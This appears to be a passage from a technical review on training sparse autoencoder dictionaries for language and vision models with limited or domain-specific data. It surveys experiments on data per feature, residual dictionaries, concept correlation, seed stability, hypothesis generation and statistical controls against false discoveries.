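A 2024 experiment on the language model Gemma 2B compared all three options, using textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with 1 million to 10 million tokens per subject. The new and residual dictionaries each had 4,096 features, two for each of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so there were 244 to 2,441 tokens per feature. The general dictionary was eight times as wide, so fine-tuning it used only 31 to 305 tokens per feature. If a textbook averages 150,000 tokens, each corpus contained roughly 7 to 67 books, far fewer than the number of features.

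Replacing Gemma's activations with the general dictionary's reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting the textbooks. At similar sparsity, the fine-tuned and new dictionaries recovered slightly more of the lost performance than the residual one did. The residual dictionary was better at finding specialised features, since its typical feature fired much less often on ordinary web text than a typical feature of the other two.

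Fine-tuning produced hardly any new features. In the physics test, the fine-tuned features closely resembled general ones, especially in their encoder rows. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Because the encoder barely changed, those texts stayed almost the same, and the features kept their old interpretations.

Reconstruction can still improve without any change to the encoder. For example, suppose a general feature has the decoder direction (1, 0), and the physics vectors on which it fires average (1, 0.2). Turning the decoder direction by 11 degrees removes nearly all of the average error.

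Two raters then scored 100 random features from the new mathematics dictionary and 100 from the residual one, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. The scale ran from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it). The residual features scored higher on average, and a test on biology gave a similar result. The raters also marked features they found particularly nice, mostly for fun. They picked 22 of the 200 residual features and 7 of the 200 from the new dictionaries.

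This test favours the residual dictionary by design. A new dictionary also has to represent verbs, punctuation and other general patterns, so a random sample of its features will include many unrelated to mathematics. The experiment covered only one model. It also gave no separate results for unseen textbooks, so some of the gain in reconstruction could be overfitting.

### Clinical questions and a million features

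O'Neill and colleagues trained new dictionaries on a larger corpus of about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. About 183,000 of the questions came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions. The corpus had roughly 50 million tokens, and each run made about one pass through it, training on 49 million. For the model Gemma-2-9B, the dictionaries ranged from 2¹⁴ to 2²⁰ features.

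| Features | Question-answer pairs per feature | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 11.9 | 2,991 |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 3.0 | 748 |
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 1.5 | 374 |
| 262,144 (2¹⁸) | 0.74 | 187 |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 0.19 | 47 |

Features outnumber question-answer pairs in dictionaries of 2¹⁸ features or more, but they never outnumber tokens. In the experiments of Koriagin and colleagues on repeated data, reconstruction levelled off at about 1,200 distinct tokens per feature. By that standard, 49 million tokens are enough for about 41,000 features, and five of the seven dictionary sizes had too little data. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from a different model and mostly from web text. O'Neill and colleagues hope to train on more than 2 billion medical tokens, which would give the largest dictionary about 1,900 tokens per feature.

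The researchers compared their clinical dictionaries with Gemma Scope, a public set of general dictionaries for the same models. The clinical dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance at every level of sparsity, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions degraded its predictions less. However, the main text describes no held-out questions. If the researchers tested the dictionaries on questions from the training set, the clinical ones had an unfair advantage, probably greatest at the largest sizes.

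O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map that predicts the remaining error, x − x̂, from x. If the map works well, it can mean that the error still contains regular structure that additional features might have captured, but shrinkage can also make the error predictable. If a dictionary made every strength 10 per cent too small, its error would be a tenth of x, even with no feature missing. Neither set of dictionaries had much shrinkage, so it does not explain the results here. The clinical dictionaries left smaller and less predictable errors, which suggests that they missed fewer features of clinical text.

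Their features also look more medical. They include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear, while the Gemma Scope examples include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Automatic interpretation scores do not capture this difference. The description of the mononucleosis feature predicted its firing with an F1 score of 1.00, but a Gemma Scope feature for forms of "get" scored 0.99, even though it is of little use to someone studying diagnosis.

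Narrow domains are not always easier to reconstruct. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features on 640 million tokens from a single source. On held-out text from the same source, the variance explained was 0.716 for Python code, 0.680 for web text and 0.667 for mathematical text. The clinical gains may therefore come partly from the repetitive style of exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues put every question into a uniform format so that the dictionaries would not need many features for layout. But the template recurs 195,000 times, and this kind of repetition gave Olah's transcoder a datapoint feature, so the dictionaries may well have a feature that reproduces part of the template.

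### A residual dictionary for United Nations debates

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) developed the residual approach, which they call SAE Boost, in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. The residual encoder takes the full activation vector x as input, and the decoder predicts the general dictionary's error. The decoder has no offset, so it adds nothing when none of its features fires.

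One test adapted a general dictionary for the model Qwen-2.5-7B to transcripts of United Nations debates. The residual dictionary added 1,024 features, with about five active at a time. Every method was trained on 1 billion tokens, or nearly a million per added feature, so data were not scarce. The table gives variance explained, with the average number of active features in brackets.

| Method | General text | UN debates |
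|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.719 (50) | 0.695 (56) |
| With residual dictionary | 0.719 (50) | 0.774 (61) |
| With 1,024 new features trained inside it | 0.716 (52) | 0.774 (64) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.515 (81) | 0.850 (50) |

Full fine-tuning reconstructed the debates best, but it ruined the dictionary for general text. The residual dictionary gave about half the improvement without harming reconstruction of general text. Results for chemistry and Russian followed the same pattern. Using the residual dictionaries for all three subjects together lowered the variance explained on the debates only from 0.774 to 0.770.

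Fine-tuning had the opposite problem in the textbook experiment, where it barely changed the features. A likely reason is that the debate run trained on at least 100 times as many tokens, though the dictionaries and training settings also differed.

A residual dictionary trained too briefly can harm performance on general text. It should add almost nothing there, but partly trained features activate on the wrong inputs. If what they add is unrelated to the remaining error, the squared error rises by the squared length of the addition. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the residual dictionary needs at least about 50 million training tokens to help with debates without harming general text. By their stricter figures, training on fewer than 100 million tokens could cut variance explained on general text by up to 31 per cent, and the change fell below 1 per cent only after about 200 million.

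The number of updates rose with the number of tokens, so these figures do not show how many distinct tokens a residual dictionary needs. They also do not contradict the textbook result, where residual dictionaries learned good features from at most 10 million tokens. The textbook experiment tested the dictionaries on their own subject, while the 50-million-token minimum depends partly on how much the dictionaries damage results on other text. A researcher with a small corpus could avoid most of that damage by using the residual dictionary only on text about its subject.

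### Concepts that a corpus omits or ties together

A narrow corpus limits which features a dictionary can learn, even if the corpus contains hundreds of millions of tokens. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on a million chatbot conversations. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens, or about 12,200 tokens per feature.

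Kissane and colleagues then looked for features related to refusal. Earlier research had found a single direction in activation space that influences whether a chat model refuses a request. They computed this direction by averaging the model's activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones. One feature from the chat dictionary approximated the direction better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary combined. The chat feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest Pile feature was broader and fired on words such as "bomb".

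Removing the chat feature's direction from the model prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction, so the feature affects behaviour. Harmful instructions to an assistant are rare on the web, although harmful text is fairly common. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the dictionary was too small to include a separate feature for such instructions.

The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on chat text with the base version of Qwen, which has no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of instructions alone also did better than one trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination of text and model, and two dictionaries can differ just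 because of their random seeds.

A concept that never appears in the corpus gets no feature. A separate problem arises when a concept appears only alongside another. Restricting a corpus to one subject makes this more likely because it removes texts in which the two concepts occur apart. Suppose the word "culture" appears 1,000 times in a general corpus, 50 of them near "bacteria". A clinical subset might keep only 60 of those appearances, including all 50 near "bacteria". The share near "bacteria" would then rise from 5 to 83 per cent.

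Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a muddy footprint and a broken window point to a burglary. In general text, each clue often appears without the other. In a corpus of burglary reports, the two could easily appear together more often than Chen and colleagues' uniqueness theorem permits.

When two features almost always occur together, a few exceptions make it possible in principle to separate them, but doing so barely reduces the training error. If the features are at right angles and equally strong, a single merged feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct every vector that contains both. On a vector that contains only one, it misses half the squared length. If two of 10,000 vectors of length 1 are exceptions, merging adds 0.0001 to the average squared error.

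Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much correlation between concepts dictionaries can tolerate. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated with it best. SpADE, a type of SAE, kept its score until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5, after which its features became less accurate. A method that trains on the differences between pairs of sentences kept its score even when the two concepts always occurred together. An ordinary SAE lacks the information these sentence pairs give about which concepts changed, so it cannot be expected to separate concepts that never occur apart.

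### Landing gear or a Boeing 737?

A small image corpus shows how hard it can be to name a feature when concepts overlap. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on 8,000 aircraft photographs. Each photograph was split into 49 patches, which gave 392,000 training vectors. That is about 48 vectors per feature, but slightly less than one photograph per feature. After 100 passes over the data, the dictionary explained 99.8 per cent of the variance on unseen photographs, so it had not simply copied its training data.

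The features were less clear than this figure suggests. Sharma selected eight that seemed interpretable. For three of them, the 50 patches with the strongest activation all came from one aircraft family. One feature fired mainly on rear landing gear, sometimes on the engine area, and only on Boeing 737s. It could stand for landing gear, the 737, or the combination. The vectors came from a network trained to tell aircraft families apart, and that network may use the combination itself, so the small corpus is not necessarily to blame.

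Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the network's prediction in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random area. But setting the feature to zero across the whole image never changed a prediction. The features therefore mark useful parts of the image, but there is little evidence that the network depends on any one of them.

### Text that the model wrote itself

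The choice of corpus also affects how many features reappear when a dictionary is retrained with a new random seed. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that dictionaries are less stable when the text is unfamiliar to the model. They had each model generate its own training corpus from only the beginning-of-text token. For each corpus, they then trained two TopK dictionaries of about 12,000 to 18,000 features with different seeds, mostly on 100 million tokens. The table shows the share of features that match one-to-one between the two dictionaries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

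| Model | Its own text | The Pile | FineWeb (web text) | Instruction datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | – | – | 61.1 to 71.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | – | – | 12.8 to 22.3% |
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% | – |

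The models' own text gave more stable features than collections of instructions and answers, and the difference was clear for Pythia 2.8B. Its features were slightly less stable than those from web text in every comparison except GPT-2 with FineWeb. Many of the gaps are only a point or two and could be due to chance, since each corpus had only two seeds. The differences between models are much larger than those between corpora.

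The instruction datasets may score low because their text is unfamiliar to the model. They may also be more repetitive than the other corpora, which would leave less variety for determining each feature's direction. One comparison supports the first explanation. Dictionaries for Pythia 2.8B agreed less when trained on text from even a smaller model in the same family (22.9 per cent) than when trained on Pythia 2.8B's own text (29.1 per cent).

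Dictionaries trained on a model's own text agreed less across seeds, but they did best in 12 of 18 cases on classification tests such as judging the sentiment of a review.

Cho and colleagues suggest using text written by the model itself in fields such as biology and robotics, where data are expensive. This text could enlarge a small corpus, but without a prompt the model writes about its usual range of subjects, so rare concepts stay rare. Prompting it with passages from the specialised corpus would produce more relevant text, but that text might repeat the same few documents in different words.

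### Better at home, uncertain elsewhere

The strongest evidence for domain training is that it improves reconstruction within the domain. In tests by Kissane and colleagues, a dictionary trained on chat text explained 81.2 per cent of the variance on chat text and 74.2 per cent on the Pile, while one trained on the Pile explained 75.4 per cent on chat text and 80.8 per cent on the Pile. Each trailed the other by about six percentage points on the text it was not trained on, so neither is better in general.

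Evidence on practical tasks is less favourable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, were almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds but distinctly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to linear probes.

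General dictionaries can also transfer poorly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other domains. Training on broader text will therefore not always fix poor transfer.

Whether domain training helps depends on how rare the concepts are in general text. Mueller and colleagues expected dictionaries trained on their generated sentences to isolate the four concepts better than public dictionaries trained on far more text. The best of them only matched the public ones, except for the paired-sentence method on one of the two models. Tense, voice and sentiment are common in general text, so a public dictionary is trained on plenty of examples. Refusals and diagnostic tests are much rarer on the web, which may be why the chat and clinical dictionaries had more to gain.

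A dictionary may be unnecessary if the researcher already knows which concept matters and has labelled examples of it. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, linear probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9.

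## Collections of a thousand to a hundred thousand texts: small dictionaries and tests on held-out data

Researchers often have a few thousand texts and an outcome to explain, such as clicks or ratings, but don't know which concepts matter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that uses a dictionary to suggest candidate concepts. It represents each text by one vector, so N is the number of texts. Its dictionaries are small enough that examples always outnumber features.

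### From embeddings to hypotheses

The vector is a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a pretrained network produces to summarise a whole text. A TopK SAE learns F features from the embeddings. A regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the outcome from the features, and the researcher adjusts the penalty until the regression uses exactly 20 of them. For each of these 20, a language model reads ten texts on which the feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and writes a label describing the difference. A second language model marks which held-out texts fit each label, and another regression tests whether those marks predict the outcome without any input from the dictionary.

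Movva and colleagues applied the method to three collections.

| Texts | Outcome | Training texts | Features | Active per text (k) | Firings per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Which of two headlines drew more clicks | about 14,000 | 256, plus a second dictionary of 32 | 8 and 4 | 438 and 1,750 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 1,024 | 32 | 6,250 |
| Excerpts from US congressional speeches | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 4,096 | 32 | 891 |

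In each of the three collections, 15 of the 20 labels significantly predicted the outcome on held-out texts, for a total of 45 out of 60. Three competing methods each produced between 20 and 24 significant labels out of 60. The significance threshold was 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20 tests), so if none of the 60 labels were associated with their outcomes, an average of 0.15 would pass by chance. Each regression includes all 20 of a collection's labels at once, so some of the 15 labels that failed may be redundant rather than wrong.

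For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock drew more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader drew fewer. In a test with known answers, the method recovered two of five categories of Wikipedia article exactly. Its labels for the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad, such as "New York State routes" instead of "roads in the north-eastern United States".

An association that holds on new texts can still have an uninteresting explanation. The label most strongly associated with Republican speakers was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers when these speeches were given, from 2005 to 2007, so the phrase may only indicate which party ran the day's business.

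### How many features for how many texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *HypotheSAEs*, the online guide to their software, suggest a dictionary size for each order of magnitude.

| Texts | Features | Active per text (k) | Texts per feature | Firings per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 8 | 39 | 313 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 | 8 | 98 | 781 |

With 10,000 texts, the running example of 16,384 features and k = 32 has only about 20 firings per feature. The smaller dictionary has more firings per feature and fewer active features to confuse with one another. By the rough averaging model used earlier for random seeds, a learned feature that fires 63 times, each time alongside three others of equal strength, would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the true feature, compared with 0.63 in the running example. The 0.98 is too optimistic because so small a dictionary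 leaves much of each embedding unexplained, and the unexplained part adds noise.

Small dictionaries learn coarser features. With 64 features and k = 4, an average feature fires on 6 per cent of texts, so a concept found in one text in 500 is unlikely to get its own feature.

These sizes are rules of thumb. The guide cites no experiment comparing them with alternatives, and Movva and colleagues departed from them in their paper. They used only 32 or 64 features for about 8,000 Wikipedia articles, and 4,096 for the speeches, four times the suggested number. They chose F and k by how well a small set of features predicted the outcome on a validation set. This is a reasonable criterion for finding predictors, but it does not test whether the features are true ones.

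The headline results are some evidence that the amount of data can limit the useful size of a dictionary. The dictionary's features predicted clicks with an AUROC 0.08 lower than the original embeddings did. Enlarging the dictionary did not recover the loss, and Movva and colleagues suggest that 14,000 headlines may be too few to make use of more features.

Early stopping also helps protect against overfitting. After each pass over the training texts, the program measures reconstruction error on the validation texts. Training ends after five passes in a row without improvement, or after 200 passes in total. A dictionary that starts to copy its training texts stops improving on other texts, so this rule should end training before the copying goes far. Early stopping cannot detect a wrong feature that reconstructs new texts well.

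With a small collection, training can also end before the program counts any feature as dead. A feature counts as dead after 256 updates without firing, and each update uses 512 texts. With 1,000 texts, one pass takes two updates, so the 100 passes in the guide's example make only 200 updates, and the auxiliary loss that revives dead features never starts.

### Why many features and few firings breed false findings

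If 16,384 features have no connection with an outcome and a researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, about 819 will look significant. Picking the 20 strongest and correcting for only 20 tests on the same texts does not help, because those 20 are the most extreme of 16,384 chance results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Its effect on rare features can be calculated for two classes of equal size. An unrelated feature is equally likely to fire on a text from either class, so the probability that all n of its firings fall in one specified class is 2⁻ⁿ. With 16,384 tests the threshold is 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million, so a feature that fires in only one class needs 19 firings to pass a one-sided test. With 64 features the threshold is 0.00078, and 11 firings are enough.

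In the running example, an average feature would pass the test only if all 20 of its firings fell in one class. At the three sizes in the guide, an average feature would pass with about 71, 60 and 57 per cent of its firings in one class, so the test could detect much weaker associations.

Splitting the data reduces the number of tests. HypotheSAEs searches all the features on the training texts but tests only 20 labels on the held-out texts. At a significance threshold of 0.0025, a label can pass with nine firings if all of them fall on the same side. However, the held-out texts cannot be used to train the dictionary.

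*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) instead uses a pretrained dictionary of about 10,000 features for collections of a few hundred texts, such as answers to open survey questions. The dictionary cannot have memorised the answers unless they were in its training data. Each text becomes a list of zeros and ones that records which features fired anywhere in it. Carlson then tests every feature, for example by comparing people who received some information with people who did not.

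To avoid missing nearly everything in such a search, Carlson controls the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries, which is less strict than controlling the probability of making any. In a simple version, a researcher tests 16,384 features at five times the Bonferroni threshold, which lowers the required number of one-sided firings from 19 to 16. The expected number of false discoveries is at most 0.25, so the probability of five or more is at most 0.25/5, or 5 per cent. Carlson's procedure gains more power by resampling the data to estimate how the features vary together, whereas Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence.

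### Knockoffs

Another way to limit false discoveries is to compare each feature with an artificial counterpart. A model-X knockoff is a synthetic variable that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but carries no additional information about the outcome. A regression receives both, and the difference in the size of their coefficients is the feature's score:

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

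If a feature tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what the other features tell us, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a score of −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless ones have a score of t or higher. The procedure takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the features with W ≥ t. The average share of false discoveries is then at most q. With q = 0.1, the 1 in the numerator means that the procedure selects either at least ten features or none.

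In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the outcome. The features came from a pretrained dictionary of 32,768 for the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at q = 0.1. This result implies that at most 11 features had a score at or below the negative threshold.

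The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian, although SAE strengths are never negative and mostly zero, so the true error rate could exceed 10 per cent. Even with the right distribution, the 10 per cent limit would apply to the average over repeated experiments, so the paper's statement that at most 10 per cent of these 129 discoveries are false is too strong.

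The method also needs more examples than features, which explains the reduction to 512. It estimates the features' covariance matrix from the data, whose smallest eigenvalue limits how far the knockoffs can differ from the originals. With fewer sentences than features, that eigenvalue is zero. The knockoffs are then copies of the originals, apart from a small numerical adjustment, so the two can't be compared. Choosing the most active features avoids this but excludes the rare ones, which are the hardest to trust when data are scarce.

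A feature can fail this test without being noise or a spurious correlation, so the test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent of the features are. A feature for past-tense verbs, for example, can be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. Duplicated features can also fail, because neither of two identical features adds information once the other is in the regression. The reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent comes from the training sentences, so it is no evidence of performance on new ones.

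### Testing labels on held-out texts

A feature that passes a statistical test still needs a name, and a name based on the few texts where it fires most strongly can easily be wrong. If a language model considers 1,000 descriptions, each true of half of all texts, then on average about one will fit any ten texts by chance. If the description must also be false of ten texts where the feature does not fire, that average drops to about 0.001, so these texts are as important as those where it does fire.

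A feature's strongest firings are also unrepresentative. In the Wikipedia data, labels based on the top tenth of a feature's firings were too specific, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that fired on articles about European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues sampled from the top fifth instead. In a collection of 1,000 texts with 64 features, the top tenth of an average feature's firings is only about six texts. The problem is worse for a datapoint feature, because it fires most strongly on its own stored text, and a label that describes that text will seem perfect.

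Labels generated for the same feature vary in quality. Movva and colleagues generated ten labels for each of 20 restaurant features and scored how well each label separated strong from weak activations. The median F1 score was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. On held-out reviews, the best labels together explained 76 per cent of the variance in ratings, and the worst explained 61 per cent.

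They also prove how much an imperfect label can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, or with and without the concept in its label. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the feature)

If a feature fires on 5 per cent of texts and its label has a precision and recall of 0.8, the limit is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. The significant headline labels had differences of 0.09 to 0.26, so a label of this quality could in principle lose the whole effect. A strong result for a feature therefore may not hold for its label, which needs its own test.

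Researchers can use held-out texts to test whether a label predicts where its feature fires and whether it predicts the outcome. HypotheSAEs ends with the outcome test. Carlson tests where features fire on a held-out sample, after writing new labels from the collection itself because the labels supplied with pretrained dictionaries are often poor on unfamiliar text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They rate it as moderate if the label yields correct predictions on unseen texts, both with and without the feature. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on difficult near-misses and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

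Testing a feature's label also requires the feature to fire on enough held-out texts. In 1,000 held-out texts, the average feature fires about 63 times in a dictionary of 64 features with k = 4, but about twice in one of 16,384 features with k = 32.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE with 3,000 features to find where one language model predicts better than another. Its inputs were words in context, together with the probabilities that the two models gave each word. A language model wrote the feature labels and checked them on up to 50 top words per feature from the SAE's own training data, which is the weaker practice. They left out features that fired fewer than ten times. They then used the stronger practice and turned eight of the findings into predictions about which model would use a given string more often in newly generated text. Six predictions held at the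 5 per cent level, and three would remain after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

### Splitting by document or person

Held-out texts provide an independent test only if they come from different sources than the training texts. Movva and colleagues kept all excerpts from each speech on the same side of the split. They also kept each headline on one side, because the same headline could occur in several experiments.

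For the speeches, this may not be enough, because party is a property of the speaker and a split by speech allows the same speaker to appear in both sets. A feature that picks up one senator's favourite phrase would then predict that senator's party on held-out speeches too. If the phrase occurs in 19 excerpts, that senator alone could supply all the firings needed to pass the strict Bonferroni test above. Congress has 535 voting members, so the dictionary of 4,096 features had 28 excerpts per feature but at most about 0.13 speakers per feature. Splitting by speaker would test whether a label applies to the party or only to some of its members.

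Cutting long documents into pieces creates the same problem. The guide to *HypotheSAEs* recommends pieces of 250 to 500 words for long texts, each assigned the whole document's outcome. Splitting makes labels easier to write and increases N, but it adds no new outcomes. Significance tests that treat the pieces as independent will give p-values that are too small.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, an October 2026 audit by Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. The researchers extracted features from about 1.47 million prompts, but these were variants of at most 22,544 multiple-choice questions, or about 65 prompts per question. They split the data by original question, so no question appeared in both the training and the test data.

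### Random networks and random features

A label that passes on held-out texts may still describe the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary, then used each label to judge which marked words had activated that feature.

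In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to nearly chance only when each occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, which destroyed the link between words and activations. A random network with consistent word vectors still gives each word a recognisable pattern that an SAE can find. The random networks' features were therefore simpler and tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to how well their labels score. Comparing features across seeds can also help, since few features of a random GPT-2 reappeared with a new seed.

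A second kind of control randomises the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automatic interpretation and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The dictionaries were trained on about 6,800 tokens per feature, so a shortage of data does not explain the small gap.

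The mildest restriction is less random than it sounds because it leaves considerable room for learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen target.

A third control, which takes the least effort, is to select features at random. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an existing method that picks 100 features to predict when a language model will answer a question wrongly. Its average AUROC on test questions was 0.775, while 100 features chosen at random from the active ones reached 0.761. Good prediction was therefore weak evidence that the method had found the right features, because information about errors was so widely spread that almost any 100 active features captured much of it.

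The audit also reports that 95.5 per cent of the selected features failed a test for artefacts, such as dependence on the answer's letter or the wording of the prompt. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, so the baseline failure rate across all features would be 59 per cent if the measures were independent.

A feature's predictive value is also a poor guide to what happens when a researcher changes the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on one set of prompts and tested them on another. When they removed single features, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for the model's gradients.

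HypotheSAEs includes a similar comparison, although it does not claim to explain how a network works. Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 raw embedding coordinates in place of SAE features. The resulting labels predicted the outcomes almost as well overall, with an average score of 0.706 against 0.717 for the SAE features. But only 30 of the 60 labels were significant, compared with 45 for the SAE features, and they matched the variables they described much less closely, with an average F1 of 0.55 against 0.84. On these collections, the dictionary helped mainly by providing distinct variables that a language model could describe accurately.
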